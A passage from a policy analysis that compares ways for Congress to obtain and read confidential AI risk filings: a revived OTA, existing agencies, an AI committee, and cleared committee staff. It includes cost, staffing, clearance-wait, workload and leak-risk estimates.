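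The adviser would have an unusually broad right to any information requested from an agency "unless the disclosure is prohibited by law". For example, the adviser could ask the Under Secretary for a developer's quarterly risk summary. The Under Secretary could argue that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the disclosure, and the adviser could reply that the Tech CONNECT Act authorizes it. Congress could avoid a long dispute by naming confidential AI filings in the bill.

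The draft should also better protect the office's independence. Both officials who appoint the adviser normally belong to their chamber's majority party, and either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution. The office could use unpaid volunteers, including engineers offered by AI companies, but the draft has no conflict-of-interest rule specifically for volunteers. The draft also has at least one mistake, giving congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser when it evidently means the one on appointing her.

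The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes adding about 100 people to STAA. They would build long-term relationships between legislators and outside experts, maintain a library of research, and organize advisory councils on subjects such as AI, with screening for conflicts of interest. The memo gives no cost, but 100 posts at GAO's average cost per post would come to about $27 million a year. The hub could help a member understand what time horizons measure, but it would be less useful for a secret filing because most of the experts on its councils wouldn't be allowed to read it.

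### A committee for AI

Chris Van Hollen, the Maryland Democrat who wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack, backs a joint committee on AI. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the joint committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

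The House could create a select committee by a simple majority vote on a resolution, without approval from the Senate or the president. The committee would expire at the end of that Congress unless the House renewed it. A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers but could last for decades, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

In either case, the committee could overcome most of the legal barriers to confidential filings if the text that created it gave it jurisdiction over the Commerce Department's AI work, subpoena power and a budget for cleared staff. For the committee to learn that a document exists, Congress would also have to pass a law requiring the executive branch to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", as officials once had to do for the atomic energy committee. Without these powers, the committee could hold hearings but might learn little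 that the companies hadn't already announced.

Chairs of existing committees have reason to resist a new one, since they would lose hearings and influence. They can also reasonably argue that AI affects the military, the courts, medicine and commerce, and that a single committee couldn't know all of those subjects well. House Energy and Commerce has already spent months on the FRONTIER Act. If a new committee had sole access to the filings, it might grow too close to the companies, as critics thought the atomic energy committee had grown to the nuclear industry. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the existing committees read the same documents.

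The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members formed in November, is a much easier alternative because nobody has to give up any power to it. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. It plans to respond to incidents, help write AI bills, and win support for those bills.

But a House caucus is an informal group of members that can't issue subpoenas or employ its own staff and has no jurisdiction over an agency. If the caucus asked the Under Secretary for a developer's incident report, its letter would have no more legal force than one from the individual members who signed it. The caucus could still persuade a committee chair to send a formal request, especially if the chair belonged to the caucus.

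### Clearing more technical staff

Another approach is to put AI specialists on the staff of the members and committees that already have access to secret material. Neither the 2023 OTA bill nor the two NSCEB drafts would reserve a post with a security clearance for an AI specialist, and the Federation of American Scientists' plans for a hub don't mention clearances.

Without passing a law, the House could change its own rules to let each member have one aide with a TS/SCI clearance, as the Senate has done since 2021. If all 435 voting members used the new clearances, investigators would have hundreds more people to check. Many members would also probably choose a defence aide over an AI expert.

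A cheaper option is for committees to hire their own specialists. A chair can already choose which staff positions carry a clearance, so the chair of House Energy and Commerce could hire someone who has tested frontier models and start the clearance process in January. Congress would need only eight people if each of the four committees due to receive emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act hired one specialist for each party. The biggest weakness is that a new chair could replace the majority's specialist, and the minority could also lose its specialist if party control changed.

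A committee could also set up an outside panel, like the Senate Intelligence Committee's Technical Advisory Group, to attract people who might never become congressional staff. But many AI experts work for developers or own stock in them, and a panel that excluded all of them would have much less recent experience to draw on.

The table compares the four approaches as they would apply to confidential AI filings.

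| | Revived OTA | Existing agencies | AI committee | Cleared committee staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal access** | The board's subpoenas, or documents a committee shares | GAO's right to agency records; the proposed adviser's untested right to information | Strong if Congress grants subpoenas and a right to be informed | Whatever the committee can obtain |
| **Technical skill** | Potentially high, but $6 million would buy only a small staff | Broad scientific skill; less experience of testing frontier models | Depends on whom it hires | High if the chair recruits for it |
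| **Independence from industry** | Fairly strong, though visiting experts may return to companies | Strong at GAO; less certain at the adviser's office | Depends on members and staff | Depends on recruits' past jobs, stock and plans |
| **Speed** | 14 days for advice; probably months for an assessment | As little as a day for advice; months for a full study | Days, once it has staff | Days, but only after a long wait for clearances |
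| **Permanence** | Permanent in law, but unfunded | STAA would have a ten-year authorization | A joint committee could last; a House panel expires with each Congress | A new chair can replace them |

### What would ten cleared experts cost?

Suppose Congress hires ten people to read AI filings for its committees. Four have tested frontier models, two are computer security specialists, two are laboratory biologists, one is a statistician, and one is a lawyer who knows how committees obtain documents.

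| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary | $190,000 | Near the top of the range that Horizon pays its fellows |
| Benefits, equipment and other overheads | 40% of salary | Assumption |
| Secure room | No extra cost | Assumption: the team uses a committee's existing room |
| Wait for a clearance | One year | Low end of the wait that the advocacy group AGI reports for House staff |
| Departures | Two people a year | Assumption |

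The yearly cost would be:

10 × $190,000 × 1.4 = $2.66 million

GAO's average cost per post gives almost the same total, $2.68 million. This is less than half of what Takano requested for OTA in 2024, and about a third of 1% of GAO's budget. The salaries might still be too low to attract people from leading AI companies. Doubling them would raise the total to $5.3 million, but Congress would have to change its limits on staff pay.

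Time would be a bigger problem than money. If Congress provided the funds at the start of fiscal 2028, in October 2027, and took three months to hire everyone, the team would start in January 2028. It could read trade secrets immediately with a committee's permission, but its members wouldn't have security clearances until January 2029, when the next Congress ended.

The team would also never have all ten people cleared for long. The average number waiting is the number who leave each year multiplied by the wait in years:

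2 × 1 = 2

So about eight people could read classified filings at any time. If clearances took two years, only six could. Congress could avoid some of the delay by recruiting people who are already cleared, perhaps from the national laboratories, though House rules might still prevent them from handling classified material right away. It could also borrow cleared officials from the executive branch. A tester on loan from the Commerce Department would understand the filings very well, but might hesitate to criticize the department she would return to.

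Eight cleared people would probably be enough. Assume that five developers each send four quarterly summaries a year, that a committee also obtains two full assessments of each developer from independent verification organizations, and that the regulator receives 40 incident reports. If a summary or an incident report takes one person two weeks to review and an assessment takes eight weeks, the work comes to 200 weeks:

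(20 × 2) + (10 × 8) + (40 × 2) = 200

Eight people who each work 45 weeks a year have 360 weeks between them. Their other work leaves 160 of those weeks for briefing members and comparing new filings with old ones. They would run out of time if the number of incident reports reached 120.

### Would more readers mean more leaks?

Every additional reader is another person who could lose a document, sell it or fall for a hacker's email. A clearance reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since Edward Snowden had one. Suppose each of the ten experts has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a serious leak. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1%:

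1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01

Now suppose that their reading gives Congress a 5% chance each year of catching and preventing a serious danger that the regulator has missed. On average, the team would do more good than harm unless a leak were more than five times as damaging as the danger. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but by this reasoning, people who want to limit access must think that leaks are likely or extremely harmful, or that Congress would rarely catch anything.

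The answer also depends on the document. A leaked quarterly summary could help a competitor or embarrass the developer, but would usually do limited damage. Leaked instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone kill a great many people, and the leak couldn't be undone. The two biologists might need to see those instructions to judge a test, but the other eight wouldn't.

Letting a few congressional experts read the FRONTIER Act's confidential reports would add less risk to trade secrets than it might seem. If 20 state attorneys general opted in to receive the reports and each had three people read them, ten congressional experts would raise the number of outside readers from 60 to 70. The experts could also read the documents at the Commerce Department and leave without copies, so hackers wouldn't have another set of files to steal.

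A developer that expects leaks might still write vaguer summaries, which would leave the regulator worse informed too. The law could limit this by specifying what each summary must contain, such as the number of test runs and the version of the model. But if the regulator didn't check compliance and nobody in Congress read the summaries, a developer could leave out the same test for years.
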